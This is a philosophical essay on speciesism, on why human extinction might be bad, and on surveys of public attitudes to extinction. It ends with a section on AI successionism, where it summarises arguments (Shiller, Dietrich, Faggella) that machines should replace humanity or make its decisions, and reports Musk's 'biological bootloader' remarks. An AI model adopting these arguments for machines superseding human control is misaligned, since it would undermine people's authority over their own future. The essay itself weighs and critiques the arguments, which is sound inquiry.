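A superintelligent AI could one day be in the position of the wise aliens, and might give the same advice. Unlike the aliens, who arrive uninvited, the AI would exist only if people built it, so resisters could start much earlier, by arguing against building it.

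### The comparison with racism

Singer thinks that racism is wrong because it gives some people's interests less weight than the equal interests of others, and that speciesism does the same to animals. If a dog's toothache hurts as much as a man's, he thinks species is no better a reason than race to give the pain less weight.

Williams thought racism and humanism differ in structure. When racists had to defend themselves, most made false claims about intelligence or character rather than merely saying "he's black", whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such claims. Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, since a racist could also treat race as a reason without further claims. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, not how they must work, and that he never claimed the difference proved humanism innocent.

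Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, gives an example that supports Savulescu. Buck, who is white, treats white people better because he disrespects Black people. He is plainly a racist, although he has never thought about anyone's moral status. Jaquet argues that people can likewise be speciesists without believing that humans have a higher moral status. The example also weakens Williams's defence that we needn't think humans are more important in absolute terms. Buck could say that white people are merely more important to him, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

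Williams noticed another difference between racism and our treatment of animals. A white man who thinks the only question about Black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves and have their own view of how to treat him. Williams thought this was the only question there could be about animals, since they can't ask for a justification or understand one. The difference is real, but it would not help humanists against a machine that could understand reasons and ask for them. Williams saw this in the case of his aliens, and wrote that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

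The comparison with racism is therefore a difficulty for Williams. If loyalty to a group needs no justification, a racist can say the same of loyalty to a race. If some loyalties do need justification, humanists have to explain why theirs is justified. They could say that all human beings share a way of life, with a long childhood, parents or others who raise them, illness, grief and the knowledge that they will die. No comparable difference in way of life separates one race from another. This seems to me their best answer, but it makes the shared life the reason for the loyalty, and being human mainly a sign of that life.

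### Whether species is the right category

Savulescu says that we have reason to value properties such as rationality and consciousness, but that belonging to a species is arbitrary because it depends on who can breed with whom or on some genetic structure. He also thinks the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care about the person who is suffering. Grau replies that if some reasons don't depend on what we care about, one of them could be a reason to care about humanity. That is possible, but anyone who has had a severe burn knows why pain is bad, and it is much harder to say what is good about being human once we set aside everything that human beings feel, think and do.

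To show that species doesn't matter, Savulescu imagines our discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects we wouldn't be very bothered. Grau agrees, but concludes that what matters to us is the everyday idea of a human being rather than the biologist's category. People had this idea long before anyone knew about genes, and our silicon neighbours would fall under it. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau credits her with a similar point.

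The philosopher Travis Timmerman tests the everyday idea further with two imagined cases. Anomaly is born to human parents, but a mutation makes her unable ever to have children with a human. She looks like any other baby, but her mental abilities will never exceed those of an average dog. Irene is a woman with a severe cognitive disability whom a wicked scientist has drugged until she looks just like a dog, though her DNA is still human. Anomaly is not human if genes define our species, and Irene is not human if appearance and behaviour do. Timmerman argues that speciesism therefore implies that one of them has a lower status, which seems absurd.

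Jaquet predicts that most people who favour humans would insist that both Anomaly and Irene are human, and would say the scientific definitions are wrong. If so, Grau is probably right that people are loyal to an everyday idea of the human. But that idea is vague. If silicon neighbours belong with us because they have always lived as human beings do, a computer emulation that remembers growing up in Leeds might have some claim to belong too. A humanist who wants a firm line between people and machines would do better to define humans by descent, but that definition would exclude her silicon neighbours.

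### What membership permits

In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, McMahan accepts for the sake of argument that sharing a species is a significant relationship, but he distinguishes helping from harming. A father has a stronger reason to help his own child than a stranger's, but his reason not to kill the stranger's child is no weaker than his reason not to kill his own. In the same way, membership of our species might be a reason to save a severely impaired human before an animal with similar mental capacities, but it could not make tormenting the animal acceptable.

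McMahan also asks how strong the relationship is. Parenthood justifies a great deal of partiality, and shared citizenship much less. He places shared species with shared race, at the weak end of the scale. He doesn't argue for this at length, and someone who thinks that all human beings share a way of life will rank species above race. But it would still be hard to rank species anywhere near parenthood. Most of us would do far more for a daughter than for a stranger in another country, though both are human.

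McMahan's points about harming count more against a common use of Williams's argument than against the argument itself. He reads the lecture as defending practices such as eating meat, but Williams said that concern for animals is part of a humane outlook and that critics of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies. If machines become able to suffer, McMahan's distinction would apply to them too. A government could help hungry people before spending anything on making machines happier, but loyalty to humans would not entitle it to torture the machines.

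### Humans who lack the favoured capacities

Personism has its own difficulty with newborn babies and with people with very severe cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia. If full moral status requires seeing oneself as a continuing self, none of them has it. If it requires only the ability to feel pain, they all have it, but so do pigs and mice. As Hull argued, an attribute all human beings share is likely to occur in other species too.

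Singer accepts this. He thinks we should raise the standing of animals, but he also accepts that killing a newborn is not wrong in the same way as killing a person. The philosopher Michael Tooley, whose definition of a person Singer endorses, would call someone with severe senile dementia an ex-person. Most people find such conclusions shocking. Their shock gives us some reason to doubt the theory that leads to these conclusions, although it doesn't refute them. That reason is stronger when the theory's starting point is no more secure than that of humanism.

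Humanism has no difficulty here, since a baby and a man with dementia are both human beings. Humanists don't have to protect embryos as well because, as Williams pointed out, one can regard an embryo as human without regarding it as a human being. He recalled the philosopher Jonathan Glover's joke that a man who was promised a chicken dinner and served an omelette of fertilised eggs would have cause to complain.

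Savulescu argues that, whatever we say, our practices show we value persons and not humans as such. For example, doctors sometimes disconnect the feeding tube of a patient who will never regain consciousness. The teaching notes on Williams raise a similar objection about the burning building, doubting that we would send as much help if we knew the person inside was in a permanent vegetative state. These examples show that a person's condition affects what we owe them, but not that being human is irrelevant. A family can agree to stop treatment because they love the patient and think he would have wanted it.

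The philosopher Cora Diamond pointed to customs that personists find hard to explain. We do not eat our dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be safe. We give a baby a name and, if she dies, a funeral. Someone who asked which of the baby's mental capacities justified the funeral would have misunderstood it. Diamond thought that such customs help to form our idea of a human being, and that this idea shapes how we see people with severe disabilities. A woman who never learns to speak has missed something that belongs to a human life, which is not true of a cat.

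Grau cites a related example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that every child has a right to learn a language but even the cleverest chimpanzee does not. A personist could try to explain this difference by what would benefit each, but the chimpanzee might gain something from learning signs too. Kieran Setiya's essay *Humanism* (2018) also defends the view that we should care about other human beings simply because they are human.

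These customs are good evidence of what people care about, but weaker evidence of what they ought to care about, since slave-owning societies had customs too. Diamond's cases are more convincing than most because they don't depend on oppressing anyone; burying a baby, for example, doesn't deprive a cat of anything.

In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), Shelly Kagan proposes a way to protect severely impaired human beings without appealing to their species. He suggests that it matters what someone could have been. A girl who suffers brain damage at birth may never be able to reason, but she could have reasoned if the birth had gone well, whereas a healthy dog could not have. Kagan calls a being like the girl a modal person, meaning one who could have been a person. He thinks modal persons may count for more than animals with similar abilities, though perhaps less than actual persons.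 Unlike loyalty to humans, his proposal would also protect an injured alien from a rational species.

Kagan's proposal fits many people's intuitions, but it has problems. If a genetic condition was present from conception, it isn't clear that the same child could have existed without it. It is also hard to say which possibilities count. If scientists invented an injection that turned puppies into rational beings, every dog that missed the injection could have been a person. Kagan could reply that only fairly close possibilities matter, but he would need to say how close. For machines, there might be no sensible way to decide which possibilities count. A company could have trained a simple program into a far more capable one, yet few people would consider the simple program unfortunate.

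It is also unclear why an unrealised possibility should matter so much. A prince who could have been king does not have a king's authority. The brain-damaged girl may move us because she has suffered a terrible loss, and because she is someone's daughter and one of us. Diamond and Williams can give these reasons directly, without appealing to what she could have become.

### How far loyalty reaches

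Loyalty can justify siding with one's own group without justifying everything done in its name. Williams acknowledged that loyalty to a people has often come with lies about how different outsiders are, and with violence against them. A resister defending humanity would have good reason to fight aliens who were killing people, but not to massacre peaceful aliens in case their grandchildren turned out hostile.

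Loyalty also doesn't settle who belongs to the group. In the description of his lecture reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), Williams says that we should argue from what we care about and consider who might belong with "us". People have widened their loyalties before. If they lived for centuries beside conscious machines that shared their work and mourned their dead, they might come to count the machines among their own, which would be consistent with Williams's argument.

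His slogan "Defend humanity" is also ambiguous. It can mean defending the human beings who are alive or making sure there will always be more of them. In his last case the two go together, because the aliens would end the species by removing the people in it. Suppose instead that the aliens harm nobody. They offer everyone a long and comfortable life, and over the years people freely decide not to have children. When the last of them dies, humanity has ended, but there was never anyone for a resister to save from the aliens.

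She might still object, just as a Basque might want people to speak Basque in two hundred years even if every speaker alive today will be treated well. Loyalty to a group can include wanting it to continue, but it doesn't have to. The survivors of a shipwreck may remain devoted to one another for life without wanting anyone to join them. To show that the human species should go on for ever, one would need to say what would be lost if it ended, even if everyone then alive had been treated well.

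## What people fear in human extinction

Some philosophers see nothing bad in human extinction if it happens because people freely stop having children. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The two sides disagree about which of the things that end with humanity matter, even if they agree on all the facts.

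### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state in which no humans are left. The difference is like the one between dying and being dead. One patient may dread a painful death but not mind the thought of no longer existing, while another may mind that thought far more than the pain.

Torres uses the distinction to sort ethical views into three groups. Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe gets worse as it kills more people, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. According to equivalence views, the situation stops getting worse, because extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early death it involves. According to further-loss views, it suddenly gets much worse, because humanity's whole future has now been lost too. Pro-extinctionists think it gets better, because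 a world without humans is better than a world with them.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, defends an equivalence view. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She tests these reasons with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any principle that allowed it. Someone dying of an engineered virus could object in this way, but people who are never conceived don't exist to object, and neither rational life nor civilization is a person. Finneron-Burns therefore accepts only the reasons that concern existing people, namely pain or death and psychological trauma.

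People who hold such a view can still regard extinction as a horror. Torres, who holds one with some qualifications, points out that a catastrophe that killed everyone would have the highest possible death toll. It might also cause a kind of suffering that no other disaster causes. Survivors of an earthquake can comfort each other with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. The narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), who outlives everyone else in a plague, has nobody to share that thought with, and in his case it would be false.

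Derek Parfit is the best-known defender of a further-loss view, which holds that extinction would be bad for reasons beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so most of human history could still be ahead.

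Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a reason for doubting that the deaths are all that makes extinction bad. If humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that others will survive them. An equivalence theorist could reply that a catastrophe makes people die sooner, so a ten-year-old girl might lose seventy years of life. This is true, but it gives no reason to regret an extinction in which people stop having children and nobody dies early.

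The South African philosopher David Benatar is a pro-extinctionist. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who is never born therefore avoids all pain and is deprived of nothing. Benatar accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and nobody is killed. He allows that creating some new people might be justified to spare the last generation a miserable end.

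Benatar's asymmetry is hard to accept. If the absence of pleasure is neutral when nobody exists to be deprived of it, the absence of pain should be neutral too, since nobody exists to be relieved. Benatar answers that we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. But we also don't celebrate the suffering avoided because nobody lives there.

### Removing one loss at a time

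An asteroid that killed everyone would cause suffering and early death. It would also prevent future people from living, destroy attributes and activities that people value, leave projects unfinished, and end the human species itself. Thought experiments can remove these five losses one by one.

If everyone died in their sleep at the same moment, without warning, nobody would feel pain, fear or grief. Most people would still think this terrible, because each person would lose years she would have enjoyed. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death does not harm the person who dies, because she no longer exists once she is dead. An equivalence theorist who agreed with him would have no objection to this painless extinction, and most of us would take that as a reason to doubt Epicurus.

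If humanity ended because people chose not to have children, nobody would die early. The last generation might be lonely and short of nurses, but we can imagine that machines would look after them well and they would be at peace with their choice. Anyone who would still regret this ending objects to something about extinction itself.

People may fear human extinction because of the people who will never live. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and an average lifespan of a hundred years. Finneron-Burns thinks we can't wrong people by never creating them. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in her contractualism rules out claims by possible people. They use an idea from Parfit's late work, that coming into existence can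 be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. It is good for her if her life goes well, and judging this doesn't require comparing her life with a state in which she had no life at all. The claims of possible people could then differ from those of people who already exist.

This reply allows for such claims but leaves it unclear who would hold them. If a couple decide against a third child, there is no child to have a complaint. If they do have the child, she has no complaint about not existing. So a claim to exist could go unmet only when nobody held it.

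People who fear human extinction seem to fear the loss of human attributes and activities, and not only the loss of happiness. Suppose the last people left the Earth to contented animals, in such numbers that the world contained as much happiness as human beings would have enjoyed. Someone who cared only about total happiness would see no loss, but most of us would, because there would be no more jokes, songs or proofs, and nobody would forgive a friend again.

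People may also fear that extinction would leave humanity's projects unfinished. In 1971 the literary historian I. F. Clarke described world peace, universal prosperity, the reign of law and the brotherhood of man as "the unfinished business of the human race". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett also felt that humanity had important business to finish, but he thought this was a personal preference and not a principle that others had to accept. If people completed physics, lived in a just peace for a hundred years and only then stopped having children, that ending would seem better than an earlier one, as a finished novel is better than an abandoned one. There would still be a good deal to regret, because most of what people value, such as singing and friendship, is not a task to be finished.

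Finally, suppose the childless people leave successors who have every attribute we value, live good lives, and take up whatever work remains, so that only the human species has disappeared.

| How humanity ends | Suffering or early death? | Future people lost? | Attributes lost? | Projects unfinished? | Species lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
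| Everyone dies asleep | Early death only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has children | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has children; happy animals remain | No | Yes, though happiness continues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has children; great projects finished first | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody has children; worthy successors remain | No | Yes, though successors live instead | No | No | Yes |

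### Whether the fear is really about attributes

The last row suggests an argument that people who fear extinction are really worried about human attributes:

1. Extinction with worthy successors seems less bad than extinction without them.
2. The two cases differ only in whether the valued attributes survive.
3. So the survival of the attributes explains why one case seems less bad.
4. So what people fear in extinction is the loss of the attributes.

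The first premise is plausible. A composer who knew that no humans would be alive in two hundred years might take some comfort that someone would still be writing music. People who value only the species would not be comforted, but they seem to be rare.

The second premise is less secure, because successors might console us in other ways. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, since no one would be left to remember them. Successors who read our books and visited our graves would prevent this. They would also live happy lives, and some people would count those lives as good whatever attributes the successors had.

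We can separate the attributes from these other comforts by supposing that the inhabitants of the imagined planet, who reason, joke and care for one another, will never hear of us. If we only wanted the attributes to exist somewhere, knowing about this planet should make human extinction seem much less bad. It may help a little, but most people would probably find it less comforting than leaving successors who had learned to sing from us. This suggests that we care where the attributes come from, and not only whether they exist.

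The step from the third line to the fourth is the weakest. Let *a* be how bad it is to lose the attributes, and *r* how bad everything else about extinction is. Extinction without successors is then as bad as *a* + *r*, and extinction with successors is as bad as *r*. Comparing the two shows that *a* is greater than zero, but not how large *r* is. Similarly, a fire that destroys a house is less bad if the house is insured, and the insurance money explains the difference. It doesn't follow that the insured family has lost nothing, or that money was all they feared losing.

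In a violent takeover, *r* is large because the successors have killed everyone. In the childless ending it should be small, and some people will find that it is zero, so the argument succeeds for them. Others will still feel that something has gone wrong, perhaps because they are imagining violence that the story rules out or doubt that the successors feel anything. Both concerns are good reasons to be careful about real machines, but they do not apply to the imagined case. If people set them aside and still regret that there will never be another human child, their regret needs a different explanation.

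### The value of a particular thing

The socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Rescuing Conservatism" that people have reason to keep the valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. Suppose a museum owns a fine seventeenth-century portrait, and a living artist offers to scrape the canvas clean and paint a slightly finer one. A curator who cared only about the amount of beauty in the museum would have to accept. Cohen thought that we would not be valuing the things we have if we kept them only until something slightly better came along. The portrait has particular value, meaning value as this individual thing, which even a better replacement would not preserve.

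The idea of particular value answers the argument about attributes, because a thing's attributes can explain why it is valuable without being what we value. A portrait can be valuable because of its light and brushwork, but its curator wants to protect that portrait, not to make sure that good brushwork exists. Similarly, reason, humour and love may be what make humanity worth keeping. Successors with these attributes would be valuable for the same reasons, but humanity would still be gone.

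Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, comes close to this view, arguing that trying to sustain humanity is the right response to its final value. This explains why the childless ending is a loss even though nobody in it has suffered and nobody who might have lived had a claim on us. But final value alone does not rule out replacing humanity. Two candles may both be beautiful for their own sake, and a host may still not care which is on the table. We can explain regret at a worthy successor only if humanity also has particular value.

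A species can be a suitable object for this attitude, though it can't be valuable in quite the way a portrait is, because its members die and new ones replace them. David Hull, who denied that species have essences, thought of a species as an individual with a history, not as a type of thing like gold. If birds exactly like dodos evolved on another planet, dodos would still be extinct. Someone who mourns the dodo mourns a line of birds that lived on Mauritius, and someone may mourn humanity in the same way.

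Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argues that wanting valuable things to last is part of valuing them. It would be strange for a man to say that he treasured his village's midsummer dance but did not care whether anyone ever danced it again. Human extinction would end all the valuable things that consist in human activity, such as graceful dancing, family celebrations and gestures of kindness.

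In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He also borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile. No one in that story dies prematurely, yet Scheffler predicts that people would lose interest in much of what they do. Researchers would see little point in starting work on a cancer cure that would take fifty years, and even reading or music might give less pleasure. Without denying that people are terrified of dying, he concludes in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, in the sense that expecting human extinction would do more damage to our ability to value other things than expecting our own deaths does.

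Scheffler's prediction about how people would feel is plausible, though no one has been able to test it directly. One difficulty is that humanity will certainly end one day, yet few people despair about that. Audiences laugh at the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding, a scene Scheffler himself discusses. Perhaps an end billions of years away is too remote to affect anyone's plans, but then the discouragement in Scheffler's stories depends on how soon the end comes as well as on whether it does.

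His stories also leave out successors. If machines carried on after us, a physicist might still see a point in her work, since they would build on it. The cancer researcher would not, because there would be no human patients. Parents who have taught their children a family song might be somewhere in between. So his argument supports concern for attributes in some cases and for human beings in others, depending on whom a person's work is for.

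Cohen separates particular value from personal value, which a thing has because of someone's own connection with it. He had used the same pencil eraser for decades and would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for one just like it, but he did not think anybody else should care about it. If humanity has particular value, an impartial alien would have a reason to regret its extinction. Personal value alone would give that reason only to human beings, and it would be like the loyalty that Williams defended.

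The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, coming from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but that in time these will probably favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants might then face a tragic conflict between duties to the people and projects they love and a duty to let humanity die out. Anyone who thinks humanity has particular value in Cohen's sense could answer that at least one impartial reason will still favour preserving it. But that reason might be weaker than the reasons for ending it. Cohen defends a bias towards existing value that still allows replacement, so a curator might reasonably give up a minor portrait to save a great one.

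### The reversal test

People may also prefer human beings to equally good successors only because human beings are already here. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the way things are "status quo bias". In an experiment that Jack Knetsch published in 1989, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then exchange it for the other. About nine in ten kept what they had received. Knetsch had decided who got which item, so the students' existing tastes can't fully explain why so many in both groups declined to trade.

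In a 2006 article in the journal *Ethics*, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias, called the reversal test. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she must think the present level is better than any nearby one. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the best point, so she needs to explain why the present level is best. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

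They add a double reversal test for people who do offer an explanation. In this test, a chemical has leaked into the water supply and will make everyone slightly less intelligent. Doctors prevent this with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so people are about to become cleverer than ever. Most people would say the doctors should not undo the treatment. But then it is hard to see why they would have refused the treatment if there had never been a leak.

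The reversal test, slightly adjusted, can be applied to humanity's replacement. Suppose that worthy successors took over peacefully a thousand years ago and that we are those successors. Someone now proposes that we stop having children and let a revived *Homo sapiens* take our place. Most of us would refuse. We would seem to favour whichever beings happened to be here, just as Knetsch's students favoured whatever they already had.

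Cohen's view predicts this pattern. If existing valuable things have a special claim, the successors should want to keep the successors and we should want to keep humanity, even if neither believes its own kind is the best possible. A mother wouldn't exchange her son for a slightly more talented boy, though she knows she would have been just as unwilling to give up the other boy if he had been hers. Nobody considers this status quo bias. But a student who has owned a mug for a few minutes has no such reason to be attached to it.

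The reversal test therefore can't show whether humanity is more like the mug or the son. It does challenge people who defend the status quo by claiming that human intelligence and lifespan are exactly right as they are. In the water supply example, the same people are alive before and after the treatment, so no one is replaced. Someone who thinks humanity has particular value can welcome the treatment and still object to successors. She would find it much harder to show that human attributes should stay exactly as they are.

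### Experiments on attitudes to extinction

So far, the evidence about what people fear has been mostly philosophers' reactions to imaginary cases. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad, and those who expected a better future thought it worse. But when the researchers asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was only 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. This suggests that most people who think extinction is bad are not strongly concerned about people who will never live, a concern that many further-loss arguments rely on.

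They then adapted Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. They classed anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

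Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences. In a fourth, the utopia version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The table shows the proportion in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

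| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People working on or most concerned about existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

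Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims and so neglect the long-term future. The sterility version, in which no one is killed, supports this explanation: twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad. The increase among American participants was weaker and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059).

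The researchers included zebras because they expected people to feel less for animal victims. That weaker sympathy may explain the result, but so may people's habit of thinking of endangered animals as species. They may want zebras to exist, as Cohen wanted to keep valuable things, without thinking that zebras have any ability horses lack. The experiment's results fit both explanations.

The utopia version has a similar problem. The researchers attribute its effect to the quality of the future that humanity would lose. But participants also read that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which the standard version did not mention. Some may have been responding to the lost culture rather than the lost happiness. All the percentages are also limited because they leave out people who ranked the three outcomes differently, including about a third of the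 Oxford students in the standard version.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. They asked whether extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither, but did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. In the United States, 69% of one sample of 185 people and 66% of another of 251 said it would be bad, as did 70% of a Chinese sample of 143. In each sample, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

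The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two concern the state of being extinct, and the third concerns the process of going extinct. Participants thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one was bad. A strict equivalence theorist could agree only if the painless extinction still cut lives short. Most participants seem to have assumed that it did, since they were imagining a catastrophe that killed everyone.

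Neither team's main questions specified whether anything would replace humanity. Most participants probably pictured an empty world, where human attributes disappear along with people, so their answers can't show how bad they would find extinction if AI successors carried on. Researchers could test this by describing the childless ending to everyone and telling only half the participants that conscious machines will go on loving and making music. If both groups rated the ending equally bad, that would be strong evidence against the idea that people fear losing human attributes. If participants told about the machines saw almost nothing bad in the ending, it would be hard to argue that many people see particular value in the human species.

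Coleman and colleagues also asked how much priority people give to preventing extinction. When one American sample was asked about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when the other American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American thought there was a 5% chance of extinction within a hundred years and that the chance would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

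In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers tried to lower that threshold. They first asked half the participants how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million people would die before preventing it should be the top priority. This lowered the typical threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. However, these participants were no more willing than the others to move resources from hospitals and schools to preventing extinction.

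## Whether machines could carry on what is valuable in humanity

The surveys asked people about extinction without saying whether anything would take our place. AI successionists expect machines to take it, and think AI is humanity's rightful heir. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters about humanity is that it has certain attributes, such as consciousness, reason and love.
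2. Machines could have these attributes to a higher degree.
3. We should bring about more of what matters.
4. So we should accept, or even welcome, machines as our successors.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives a detailed version of this argument. He measures what matters by well-being, or how well a life goes for whoever lives it. He assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that leaving out our faults will be fairly easy. Evolution shaped humans to survive rather than to be happy, so we grow old, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. Engineers designing a mind from scratch would not have to copy these faults.

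Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He argues from the opposite case, in which a government burns cheap coal that makes people richer now and life much worse in two hundred years. The policy also affects who meets and marries whom, so the people who suffer from it would never have been born without it. Most of us still think the policy is wrong, even though it doesn't make any of those people worse off than they would have been. The objection must therefore be that the government chose a future with worse lives over one with better lives. Shiller thinks the same reasoning tells us to choose better lives when we can do so at little sacrifice.

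Shiller concludes that once machines can live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the land, energy and materials to them. Nobody would have to die early or act against their will. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, saying only that stepping aside is the good and decent thing to do. He also accepts that readers who can't believe his conclusion may treat the argument as evidence against one of his assumptions.

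Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), reached a similar conclusion from how badly people behave. He blames evolution for much of our worst behavior, including rape and the abuse of stepchildren, and doubts that education can cure it. He therefore proposes that we build machines with only our good traits and then let ourselves die out. His doubt about education is the weak point in this argument. Scientists still dispute the evolutionary explanations he relies on, and an inherited tendency can lead to very different amounts of violence in different societies. Historians estimate that England's murder rate fell by more than nine-tenths between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

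### Who wants a successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls his goal a "worthy successor". In a 2025 *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says advanced AI should aim at a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops from then on. He calls what the successor should carry on "potentia". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, who used to believe in replacement himself, says the best definition he can offer for the word is "the spark of life", which would be hard to check for in a machine.

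In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter, Sigal Samuel, that he would not mind if humans died out. He said that AI systems learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

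Others disagreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued for keeping AI as a tool, and a biologist wanted people to merge with machines. Samuel considers successionism highly influential. The guest list shows that influential people are interested in it, but some may have come out of curiosity, so the list can't show how many hold the view.

Wanting an AI to decide the future is also different from wanting human beings to die out, because people would lose control but might go on living. The research group Forethought outlines a case for handing decisions to AIs on the grounds that they would make much better ones. In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), someone who builds AI at a large company expects a benevolent machine to rule us permanently, and prefers this to everyone dying.

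It is less clear what Elon Musk wants. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humanity was not just the "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. If humans are one, Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains, all that remains for us is to watch. A year later Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human, according to a news report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

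On 5 October 2026, however, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Among the reactions collected in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that we are building a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported instead that he had recast an old warning while keeping his concerns about safety.

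Musk now seems to count as a success something he used to dread, which fits successionism. But he did not say that people should disappear. A mother can call raising an independent daughter a great success without wanting to die when the girl leaves home. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had already inferred from an interview that Musk would be satisfied with conscious, intelligent AIs and was not very concerned about human survival, though this is a critic's summary rather than a statement by Musk.

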